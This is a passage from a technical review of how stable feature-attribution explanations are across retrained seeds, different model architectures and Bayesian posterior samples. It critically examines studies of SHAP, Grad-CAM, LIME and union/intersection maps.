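Apicella and colleagues mention chance as one possible reason why the sources differ less on images. The top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, which they argue makes incidental agreement more likely than on tabular data, where the top 10% is only "a handful of features".

The expected overlap of two random sets is $k/d$. If $k is always 10% of $d$, this is about 0.1 for inputs of any size, such as $307/3072=0.10$ for CIFAR-10 and $2/21=0.095$ for Waveform. The top 10% for ISOLET is about 62 features.

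Chance overlap varies more when the input is smaller. Two random pairs of Waveform features have no feature in common 81% of the time and otherwise overlap by half or completely, which gives a standard deviation of 0.20. For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is 0.016, so almost every pair of random maps has an overlap between 0.05 and 0.15. Two random CIFAR-10 maps are nearly certain to share at least one value, which may be what the remark refers to, but the average score is no higher.

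Chance overlap on images could still exceed 0.1 for a different reason, which is that photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

### Individual features and broad groups

Explanations that name broad groups of features often survive retraining better than those that name individual features. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, for example, copies of delivery-route networks trained with different seeds agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. When the study added up the attributions by type of constraint, such as vehicle capacity, geography or time windows, the copies agreed on the most important type in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on which of six designs they shared.

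Part of this difference comes from unequal rates of chance agreement. The networks plan routes for 50 customers, so two copies that each picked a stop at random would agree 2% of the time, and 50% is far above that. With four types of constraint, random agreement is 25%, and chance agreement is much higher if one type is usually the answer. If two copies each gave capacity as the answer in 90% of cases, independently of each other, they would agree in at least 81% of cases. Agreement of 99% may mean only that a design gives the same answer for nearly every decision.

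The rate of agreement also depended on the design. In three of the designs, hard rules prevent the network from choosing an impossible stop, and copies agreed on the type of constraint between 81% and 99% of the time. In the other three, the network has to learn the constraints from penalties, and agreement fell to 63% for two of them. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* attributes this to decisions that draw on more features, so that no single type clearly dominates. Even where copies agreed, the type identified could depend on the explanation method. For one encoder, gradients gave most weight to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave most to time windows.

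Two other studies also found stable explanations at a coarse level. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tests whether a model relies on a misleading cue by scoring image regions with Grad-CAM and correlating the scores of different models. The main correlations were stable across several seeds for both ResNet50 and InceptionV3. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict which molecular fragments an immune receptor will recognise. For two models with three seeds each, the explanations concentrated on similar parts of the receptor.

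The second study compares only three seeds, and does so by inspecting charts. Still, both results are plausible given the other evidence. If two networks rely on neighbouring pixels or closely related features, adding up the scores within a region removes the difference. This makes the explanation more stable for a doctor who only needs to know which lobe of the lung mattered, but it does not help determine which of two overlapping measurements the network used.

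### The amount of training data

More training data should narrow the range of models that fit, and it may bring their explanations closer together. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested this on five public datasets, including records on credit, diabetes and heart disease. They chose the three best types of model for each dataset and trained them on samples that started at 16 records and doubled each time. The SHAP explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 records and generally converged with more.

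None of the models was a neural network, and comparing types of model does not isolate the effect of a seed. Poiret and colleagues also trained each model on ten overlapping parts of each sample to measure the effect of changing the training data. Agreement between these versions rose with sample size on three datasets, with correlations of 0.89, 0.46 and 0.41, but only the first remains significant at the 5% level after their correction for multiple tests.

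The comparison between model types gave stronger correlations, of 0.77 to 0.88, on the same three datasets. But the method itself produces some of this convergence. It compares each model's explanation with the average of all the models' explanations at the largest sample size. As a model's sample approaches that size, its explanation becomes one of those in the average, so it would tend to move closer to the average even if the models never came to agree with one another.

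The remaining two datasets are exceptions. On one, the models were highly accurate and agreed even with small samples. On the other, German Credit, they never learned to predict well and their explanations did not reliably converge. Some models had similar explanations at small sample sizes despite predicting poorly, then diverged, and then agreed again as the data grew. Agreement on a small dataset is therefore not a sign that the models have found the right features.

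Evidence from neural networks supports the warning about small samples. An extreme case is *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), which uses gradients to select features of coral samples. Networks with the same initial weights but different training samples selected feature sets that overlapped by 0.13 to 0.30. The overlap was lower between networks with the same training samples but different seeds. With so little data, the initial weights affected which features were selected more than the choice of training samples did.

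A large dataset may not be enough to make explanations converge for neural networks. The standard training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images, yet the ResNet18 networks that Watson and colleagues trained on digits had a consistency of 0 on the measure they used.

### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it. They take a network already trained on a large body of text, add a small new output layer, and train it on labelled examples. Copies fine-tuned with different seeds therefore start from almost the same weights. Poiret and colleagues suggest that a shared starting point like this could make explanations more similar.

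The most thorough test comes from Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to tell opinion pieces from news reports, using 200 different seeds. The seed set the initial weights of the output layer, the order of the articles and the units that dropout switched off. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which is deterministic, to explain the predictions for two short texts whose labels the models agreed on. The table gives the correlation between different models' explanations.

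| Copies compared | Accuracy | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 95.0–95.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 95.3–95.6% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6% | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Narrowing the range of accuracy from 3.5 points to 0.3 did not raise the correlation. The 50 most accurate copies agreed slightly more than the rest, but the confidence intervals overlap. This is about the most direct test there is of whether equally accurate networks give the same explanations. However, it covers only two texts, and the correlation was more than twice as high for one as for the other.

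Because averages like these could come from many similar explanations and a few outliers, Bogaert and colleagues also looked at individual copies. For one news article, two copies highlighted mostly punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. A third highlighted political actors such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three classified the article correctly, but a reader who saw only the third explanation would get a quite different idea of how such a model recognises news than a reader who saw only one of the other two.

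Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives and the number of quotation marks. It gave the same explanations every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. The support vector machine for digits likewise had stable explanations but lower accuracy.

Caraker and colleagues found much more agreement. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact English language model, with five seeds to recognise positive and negative sentences. They then ranked the words by attributions based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each word. The rank correlation between copies was about 0.96, and the order was unstable for 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words. Training for three passes through the data instead of one did not change this percentage. The results may differ from those for CamemBERT because attention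 depends mainly on weights that all the copies inherit, whereas relevance propagation starts at the output and passes through the new layer, whose initial weights are random.

When Caraker and colleagues instead added random noise to DistilBERT's attention weights, 88% of pairs became unstable. They treat the noisy copies as representative of the full Rashomon set, and the fine-tuned ones as the part that ordinary training reaches. This is valid only if the noisy copies are about as accurate as the original, and adding random noise does not guarantee that. For ordinary retraining, the relevant figure is 14.5%.

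The effect of the seed may also depend on the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, with ten seeds each. On meaningless sequences with random labels, where there was nothing to learn, the position of the most important word followed a different pattern for each seed. The second task was to recognise texts that describe causes and effects, and nearly all the models' answers were correct. Each text had three sentences, and for every seed the most important word appeared about equally often in the first, second and third.

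Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that different seeds tend to find the same causal signal, but their measure can't establish that. The test data contain each group of three sentences in all six possible orders. A model that always relied on sentence A would therefore highlight the first, second and third positions equally often, and so would a model that always relied on sentence B. The two models would look perfectly consistent even though they never highlighted the same sentence.

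### Larger language models

There is very little evidence on large language models. The largest language model that any of these studies retrained is ModernBERT, with 149 million parameters, while many models in current use have billions. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) extends the 200-seed design to more datasets and to English, but it still uses the base versions of CamemBERT and RoBERTa, a similar English model.

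Bogaert and colleagues varied the seed only in fine-tuning, the last and shortest stage of training, and time is an obvious reason. For CamemBERT, they list 13 days for the original training and four minutes for each pass of fine-tuning. Repeating the original training 200 times at that rate would take about seven years. Without such repeats, the results don't show how far the explanations of two language models would differ if the models had learned from the same text with different initial weights.

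Some studies of larger models report results for several seeds without retraining the model itself. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) examines a model with 7 billion parameters and matches 93% of features across five seeds, but only the sparse autoencoder was retrained.

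## Different kinds of model with equal performance

People who replace a network often switch to a different architecture rather than retraining the old one. Even if retrained copies of the old network all give similar explanations, a new architecture with the same accuracy may give different ones.

### Six networks that judge authenticity

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) measured agreement both within and across architectures. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, or how natural each one looked. The networks had to predict each image's average rating. Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know whether heatmaps could reveal which parts of an image people rely on. This would be hard to believe if equally good models highlighted different parts.

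The study used six image networks that others had trained and kept their weights fixed. One of them, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet50 trained on images without labels. On top of each fixed network, or backbone, the study trained ten small "heads" that turn the backbone's output into a rating, using different random seeds and different splits of the data.

To measure agreement within an architecture, the researchers generated a heatmap for each test image from each of the ten copies, correlated the heatmaps for each of the 45 pairs of copies, and averaged the correlations. To compare architectures, they first averaged each architecture's ten heatmaps into a prototype, then correlated the prototypes. The table shows how well each architecture predicted the ratings and how closely its copies' heatmaps agreed.

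| Backbone | Correlation with ratings | Adjusted for quality | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU, top 5% | LIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

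The paper's abstract calls EfficientNetB3 particularly stable, but it has the lowest LIME correlation in the table and the second-lowest with Grad-CAM.

Agreement across architectures was much lower. With Grad-CAM, correlations among the four networks other than VGG tended to be positive but low to moderate, and the VGG heatmaps looked different from the rest. Correlations were also low with LIME. With the third method, occlusion with squares of three sizes, correlations were close to zero for every pair of architectures except the two VGG networks, which reached 0.35. Correlations varied widely around these averages, however, and even occlusion gave values above 0.5 for some images.

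Averaging heatmaps from ten copies of an architecture removes some of the noise from individual copies, which makes different architectures look more alike. If that noise is independent, the Grad-CAM correlation between a single DenseNet161 and a single EfficientNetB3 would be about a sixth lower than the correlation between their prototypes. Occlusion was too slow to run on ten copies, so Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one copy of each architecture. They therefore couldn't measure how well two copies of the same architecture agree under occlusion, and the near-zero correlations can't be attributed to architecture alone.

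DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins are a weaker example of equal performance with different explanations than they appear, because their heatmaps came from modified networks that were less evenly matched than the originals. Before explaining the test images, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed parts of each network's last convolutional layer if doing so reduced its error on those same images. This raised Barlow Twins' correlation with the ratings to 0.80 and DenseNet161's only to 0.65.

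### Frozen backbones and image quality

Heatmaps agree closely within each architecture largely because the backbones were frozen. Grad-CAM combines the same grids for all ten copies, so only the weights and the choice of which grids to remove can differ. The correlation of 0.99 therefore shows only that the ten heads used the backbone in much the same way. Retraining the whole network often changes the heatmaps considerably. Switching architecture replaces the backbone as well as the head, so the experiment exaggerates the difference between changing the seed and changing the architecture.

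The VGG networks also seem to have learned a different task from the others. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network can predict authenticity fairly well by predicting quality. The "adjusted for quality" column shows the correlation that remains between predicted and actual authenticity after removing what quality explains. It is close to zero for both VGG networks and modest for the others, at 0.24 or less. The VGG networks' predictions also matched the quality ratings better than the authenticity ratings. If these networks predict quality while the others also respond to authenticity, their heatmaps ought to differ.

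Re Depaolini and Hasson also tested whether images with more consistent explanations have more accurate predictions. For each image, they compared the agreement among an architecture's ten heatmaps with the average error of its ten predictions. Across six architectures and four measures of agreement, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.10, and none was significant. This suggests that consistent heatmaps are a poor guide to which predictions to trust. With 138 images, a correlation would need to be about 0.17 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

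### Networks fine-tuned in full

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole networks instead of only the heads. They compared ResNet50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes an image as a sequence and keeps a running summary of the earlier parts. The tasks were to identify bird species, emotions in faces and diseases in chest X-rays. The table gives each network's accuracy and the correlation between heatmaps.

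| Task | ResNet50 | Transformer | Mamba | ResNet50 and transformer | ResNet50 and Mamba | Transformer and Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.5% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Faces | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| X-rays | 78.5% | 81.3% | 63.6% | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The X-ray result is the most relevant to a hospital. ResNet50 and the transformer had AUCs of 0.898 and 0.899, but the correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.22.

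Each architecture had its own explanation method: Grad-CAM for ResNet50, and different versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for the transformer and Mamba. Mamba's low correlations may therefore come from its method, which produced scattered points on the faces. The methods were the same for birds and X-rays, so the choice of method can't by itself explain why ResNet50 and the transformer agreed much more on birds. But some of the agreement on birds and faces may only reflect where the subject is in the picture, and Stefani and colleagues don't report how much agreement to expect by chance.

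Using one method for every architecture would not fully solve the problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight architectures and found that how well a method works depends strongly on the architecture. Methods related to Grad-CAM located objects best for convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers that use a form of attention that needs less computation. Two networks' heatmaps from the same method can therefore differ because the method works better on one of the networks.

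### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Thackshanaramana compares less similar kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. The main experiment uses four tree-based models, which predict through series of yes/no splits, and logistic regression, which is linear. Three of the tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The fourth, a random forest, averages trees built separately. Average accuracy was between 81.8% and 82.7% for the tree-based models and 79.2% for logistic regression.

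The comparisons include only test inputs to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total. This does not control for calibration, because one model might give that label a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95.

Across 93,510 comparisons of SHAP attributions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a further test, six linear models had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.42 with the tree-based models. Thackshanaramana concludes that the hypothesis class, the set of functions a type of model can represent, determines the explanation.

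Of the comparisons between tree-based and linear models, 87.6% had at least one difference among the three most important features. In a dataset about income, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. A fairness auditor who looked only at the top three features would notice sex in logistic regression but not in XGBoost. However, family relationship overlaps with sex, since categories such as "husband" and "wife" also reveal it.

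Thackshanaramana's central evidence is an experiment that trained every model on the same data. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings don't use random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. XGBoost and LightGBM, which are different tree-based models, had an average correlation of 0.734 in the main experiment.

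The explanation method may also account for part of the gap between trees and linear models. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out that, in the standard software, the two are designed to calculate different quantities and also use different methods. What TreeSHAP calculates also depends on its settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that versions of SHAP that treat correlated features differently can give contradictory explanations for tabular data.

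With LIME, which works the same way for every model, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The correlation between tree-based models barely changed, at 0.658, but the correlation between trees and linear models rose to 0.580. One would expect this if the two SHAP algorithms had created some of the gap. Thackshanaramana instead suggests that LIME hides real differences because it approximates every model with a linear one. Both explanations could be true. The LIME test covered only five of the datasets.

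The results for neural networks are quite different. A separate comparison measured how well models agree within and across three classes.

| Models compared | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
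| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Explanations from two neural networks with the same architecture matched each other only slightly better than they matched those from a model of another class. Thackshanaramana attributes this to chance in training and accepts that the theory doesn't cover it. The claim that hypothesis class determines the explanation is therefore much better supported for trees and linear models than for neural networks. The study also doesn't compare two neural architectures, so it can't show what happens when a hospital replaces one network with another of a different architecture.

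### Do feature interactions explain the gap?

Thackshanaramana offers a proof that the gap between trees and linear models must exist whenever the effect of one feature in the true pattern depends on the value of another. Unlike linear models, tree-based models can learn such interactions.

Suppose three independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a tree-based model has learned the logit

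$$z=6x_1+1.5x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_3$$

The closest linear model has the logit $6x_1+1.5x_2+x_3$. For any $c$ from 0 to 2, both models always give the same label, because the first feature outweighs everything else. SHAP divides the interaction equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$. If $c=2$ and all three features are 1, the attributions are (7, 1.5, 2) for the tree-based model and (6, 1.5, 1) for the linear one. The second most important feature is $x_3$ in the tree-based model and $x_2$ in the linear one, and the Spearman correlation between the attributions is 0.5. More data would not remove this difference, because the linear model cannot learn the interaction.

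An interaction can produce a gap in this way, but only if it is strong enough to change the order of the features. The theorem is stated for any interaction, however weak. If $c=0.5$, the size of the tree-based model's attribution for $x_3$ is always between 0.75 and 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 for $x_2$, so the two models rank the features identically on every input.

A more serious problem is the step meant to show that tree-based models with the same labels have the same SHAP values. It relies only on the labels agreeing and uses no property of trees. If it were valid, it would also show that a tree-based model and a linear model with the same labels have the same SHAP values, and there would be no gap. The step fails because SHAP values for a probability or logit depend on more than the label. In the example of the hospital that records temperature twice, two trees could split on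 different temperature columns and agree on every patient, yet the version of SHAP that ignores correlations would give them different attributions.

The experiments fit the interaction theory only loosely. On a banknote dataset with four features, fewer than 13% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 61% on a text dataset with 856 features. A dataset with more features may contain more interactions, but it also has more overlapping features and more small attributions that can easily swap ranks.

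In an independent study, *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) found a large gap that interactions can't explain. González trained 12 types of model to predict which of 199 mutated protein fragments trigger an immune response, and used the same SHAP algorithm for every model. Eleven had similar balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes), between 0.70 and 0.76.

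In five models, including logistic regression and a neural network, the gene that a fragment came from received 69% to 82% of the total attribution. In the six tree-based models, it received at most 4%, and the leading feature was the variant of HLA, the molecule that displays the fragment to immune cells. The XGBoost model that González explained uses trees with a single split, which can't combine two features, yet the gene received no attribution. The neural network can represent interactions, but most of its attribution went to the gene, as in the linear models.

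A more likely cause is how each type of model handles a feature with many categories. There were 173 genes among the 199 fragments. Linear models and neural networks learn a separate weight for each gene, whereas a tree gains little from splitting off one or two fragments. When González shuffled the genes at random among the fragments and retrained the models, the gene feature kept about the same share of the attribution in four of the five models. Removing the gene feature lowered mean balanced accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.714.

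González calls the gene's high share an artefact. The share is misleading about biology, but the SHAP values may still describe the fitted models correctly, since the models' outputs do change with the gene. González computed the SHAP values on the same fragments used to train the models, so the values included the full effect of weights that had memorised individual genes. Two models can therefore perform equally well while only one relies on a useless feature.

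### The Explanation Reliability Score

Thackshanaramana proposes a score that measures, for a single input $x$, how well the explanations from $k$ different models agree. The models must all give $x$ the same label. If $a_i(x)$ is the attribution from model $i$ and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, the score is the average over all pairs:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(a_i(x),a_j(x)\bigr)$$

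A score above 0.7 is supposed to mean that an explanation is likely to be stable and can be reported with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the explanation is tentative and should come with a warning. Below 0.5, no single model's explanation should count as definitive.

In the worked example, five models all rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. XGBoost gives most weight to prior convictions (0.38) and then age (0.24), while logistic regression puts age first (0.42) and prior convictions second (0.29). The defendant's score is 0.38, so Thackshanaramana recommends sending the case to a human reviewer instead of reporting either explanation.

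The paper gives the correlation between these two explanations as 0.30, but its printed weights give about 0.66 if a feature missing from one list counts as zero. The score of 0.38 can't be checked this way, because the paper doesn't print the other three models' weights. But for that score to be right, the other nine pairs would have to average less than 0.4, even though six of the ten pairs contain only tree-based models, which usually agree much better than that. The example is therefore weak evidence about the difference between trees and linear models.

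To test the cutoffs, Thackshanaramana calculated the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed on 89.2% of inputs with scores above 0.7 and 34.1% of those with scores below 0.5. This suggests that the score can separate stable explanations from unstable ones. The test doesn't justify the exact cutoffs, because they come from the same datasets as the test, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges. Four of the five models are tree-based, so the fifth model was usually another tree-based model.

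The score depends heavily on which models are in the set. Suppose the four tree-based models rank the features identically and each has a correlation of 0.3 with logistic regression. The score over all ten pairs is $(6\times1+4\times0.3)/10=0.72$, which counts as high agreement, even though the linear model's explanation is substantially different by the study's own standard. Based on the averages from the main experiment, the typical score would rise from 0.57 to 0.68 if logistic regression were left out. A set of neural networks with the same architecture would typically score about 0.55. Anyone who uses the score should choose the set in advance and include the kinds of model that could realistically replace the current one.

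A high Spearman correlation also doesn't guarantee that the models agree on the main reason for a decision. With 20 features, swapping the top two lowers it only from 1 to 0.998. For a defendant who is told only the main reason, checking how many of the models share the same top-ranked feature would be more useful.

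## Explanations of models sampled from a Bayesian posterior

Retraining a network or switching to another architecture produces a handful of models to compare, but we can draw as many as we like from a Bayesian neural network. It has a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed value for each, and every set of weights drawn from that distribution is a network with its own explanations.

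### Approximating the posterior

Bayesian training starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights $\theta$ is before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the true labels. If the prior is a bell curve around zero, ordinary training with a penalty on the squared weights looks for the single most probable $\theta$. Nobody can calculate the whole posterior for a large network, because $p(D)$ is an integral over all possible weights, so researchers use an approximate posterior, $q$.

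- The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the weights of a trained network. The curve is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it hardly changes. This takes one extra pass through the training data.
- Variational inference trains a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.
- Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on after training, so every prediction uses a different random selection of units.
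- A deep ensemble trains several networks with different random seeds and treats each one as a sample.

A deep ensemble is thus a set of retrained copies. The other three methods need only one training run, so they are useful for people who want to know how stable an explanation is but can't retrain the network repeatedly.

### The explanation distribution

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out a procedure that works with any explanation method and any of these approximations. (A later version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.)

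1. Draw $S$ sets of weights from $q$.
2. Compute the attribution for the same input and the same class with each set of weights.
3. Summarise the $S$ attributions, or sort them into groups of similar ones.

In their experiments, 100 samples were enough for a stable but coarse picture. *Bayes-PD* (Amiaud-Plachy, Bent and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to a network that predicts how strongly antibodies bind to a target, to find the parts of the protein that matter most for binding. It used variational inference for the weights and Integrated Gradients for the explanations.

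Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a formal definition. Let $h_x(\theta)$ be the attribution for input $x$ when the network has weights $\theta$. The explanation distribution $Q_x$ assigns to any set $A$ of attributions the probability

$$Q_x(A)=q\bigl(\{\theta : h_x(\theta)\in A\}\bigr)$$

For example, the probability that sneezing is the most important feature for a patient is the total probability, under $q$, of all the weights that make it the most important. The ideal version, $P_x$, uses the exact posterior instead of $q$.

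The usual summaries treat each feature separately. Let $r_i^{(s)}$ be the attribution of feature $i$ in sample $s$.

| Summary | Definition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r_i=\frac1S\sum_s r_i^{(s)}$ | Typical attribution |
| Standard deviation | $\sigma_i$, the spread of $r_i^{(s)}$ over $s$ | Disagreement between samples |
| Coefficient of variation | $\sigma_i/\lvert\bar r_i\rvert$ | Disagreement relative to the mean |
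| Percentile | Value that a given share of the samples do not exceed | Cautious or inclusive map |
| Agreement | Share of samples with $r_i^{(s)}>\delta$ | How often a feature passes a threshold $\delta$ |

If equally good networks rely on different features, a high standard deviation across their explanations describes them accurately. It is therefore not a reliable sign that an explanation is poor and unclear to the user, which is how *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) treats it.

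Low variation between the explanations of sampled models can mislead, because a method that hardly responds to the weights will give similar explanations whichever weights we draw. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, calculated the coefficient of variation for several explanation methods and found low uncertainty for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on its way back through the network. But *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had found that Guided Backpropagation maps change little when the network's later layers are randomised.

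If the explanation method is itself random, as LIME is, its noise adds to the spread. Measuring that noise requires running the method more than once on each sampled network. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per network, so they could estimate only the total spread.

The summaries have two kinds of error. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as $S$ grows. For a feature whose attribution always lies between 0 and 1, the sampling error in the mean is below 0.14 with at least 95% probability when $S=100$, and quadrupling $S$ halves that bound. The second is the distance between $Q_x$ and $P_x$, which more samples do not reduce.

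### What the mean map can hide

In the hospital example, the two temperature columns are identical, so the logits $3x_1-x_2$ and $3x_2-x_1$ are equal on every real record. For a patient with a 1 in each column, both logits are 2, but input-times-gradient gives the attributions (3, −1) for the first and (−1, 3) for the second. Suppose 50 of 100 posterior samples have the first logit and 50 the second.

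| Summary | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| 5th percentile | −1 | −1 |
| 95th percentile | 3 | 3 |
| Share of samples above zero | 50% | 50% |

In the mean map, both columns count moderately towards the prediction, but in every sampled network, one counts strongly towards it and the other counts against it.

The standard deviation is twice the mean, which is a warning, but it doesn't show that there are two groups. Every number in the table would be the same if 25 samples each gave (3, −1), (−1, 3), (3, 3) and (−1, −1). We can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the features together. The correlation between the two columns' attributions is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

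The mean map, (1, 1), is still the exact attribution for the averaged logit, $x_1+x_2$, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Bykov and colleagues prove that averaging attributions in this way explains the averaged output for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, but this does not hold in general for Grad-CAM or LIME. A hospital could therefore show its doctors the mean map if it averages the logits of all 100 networks, but should not if it uses only one of them.

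Bykov and colleagues cluster the sampled attributions and average each cluster. With a small dropout network and one picture of trousers, they obtained seven clusters with visibly different mean maps. These maps reveal more than a single average would, but they are weaker evidence that the network has seven distinct strategies, because clustering algorithms can also divide a smooth cloud of points into groups.

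### Union and intersection maps

A single heatmap can show how much the samples agree if each pixel shows a percentile of its attributions across the samples. The "intersection" map that Bykov and colleagues propose uses the 5th percentile, so about 95% of the samples give a pixel at least the attribution shown. Their "union" map uses the 95th percentile, so a pixel can be bright even if only about one sample in twenty gives it a high attribution. For a photograph of a cat, the intersection map highlighted only the eyes and nose, while the union map included the whiskers, which the ordinary heatmap had left out.

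A third map, UAI+, shows how often a pixel's attribution passes a small threshold, set at 5% of the largest attribution in any sample. (The printed formula gives the share below the threshold, but the results make sense only for the share above it.)

The main test used handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so only the digit could help with classification. Bykov and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 10,000 test images and scored the maps by AUC and mass accuracy. AUC here is the probability that a random pixel on the digit has a higher value than a random pixel in the background. Mass accuracy is the share of positive attribution that falls on the digit.

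| Map | Ensemble, AUC | Ensemble, mass | Laplace, AUC | Laplace, mass | Dropout, AUC | Dropout, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the mean weights | | | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

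Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map shows more of what the networks have learned about the digit, while the intersection map shows less but is more trustworthy in what it highlights.

A high AUC for the union map may reflect noisier attributions on the digit, rather than features that only some of the networks use. The intersection maps have AUCs of around 0.16, so their values are usually lower on the digit than in the background. A map that only left parts of the digit blank would still score about 0.5 or more. Scores as low as 0.16 can occur when attributions on the digit vary more in both directions. Suppose attributions average zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 on the digit and 0.1 in the background. The 95th percentile is then 1.64 on the digit and 0.16 elsewhere, so the union map separates the digit from the background perfectly even though no pixel counts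 towards the prediction on average.

The mass accuracy of the intersection map is better evidence. In the ensemble, nearly all the positive attribution that remained at the 5th percentile was on the digit. With Laplace, however, the intersection map scored 0.78, below the mean map's 0.85. The standard deviation of the intersection score across images was 0.41, about what we would see if 78% of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Perhaps about a fifth of the images had no pixel with positive attribution at the 5th percentile.

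Bykov and colleagues also trained a network on patches of tissue from 200 lung cancer cases and compared its heatmaps with the cancer cells pathologists had marked. The AUC was 0.65 for the ordinary heatmap, 0.61 for the 5th percentile and 0.72 for the 95th. They suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main danger, and low percentiles for pointing a pathologist to the areas where the network's certainty is highest. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test whether either map helps a pathologist.

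A standard set of photographs has a known flaw, a watermark that often appears on pictures of horses. The watermark stayed bright in the intersection map, so the classifier's reliance on it was not limited to one draw of the weights.

### Three sampled networks and one voltage signal

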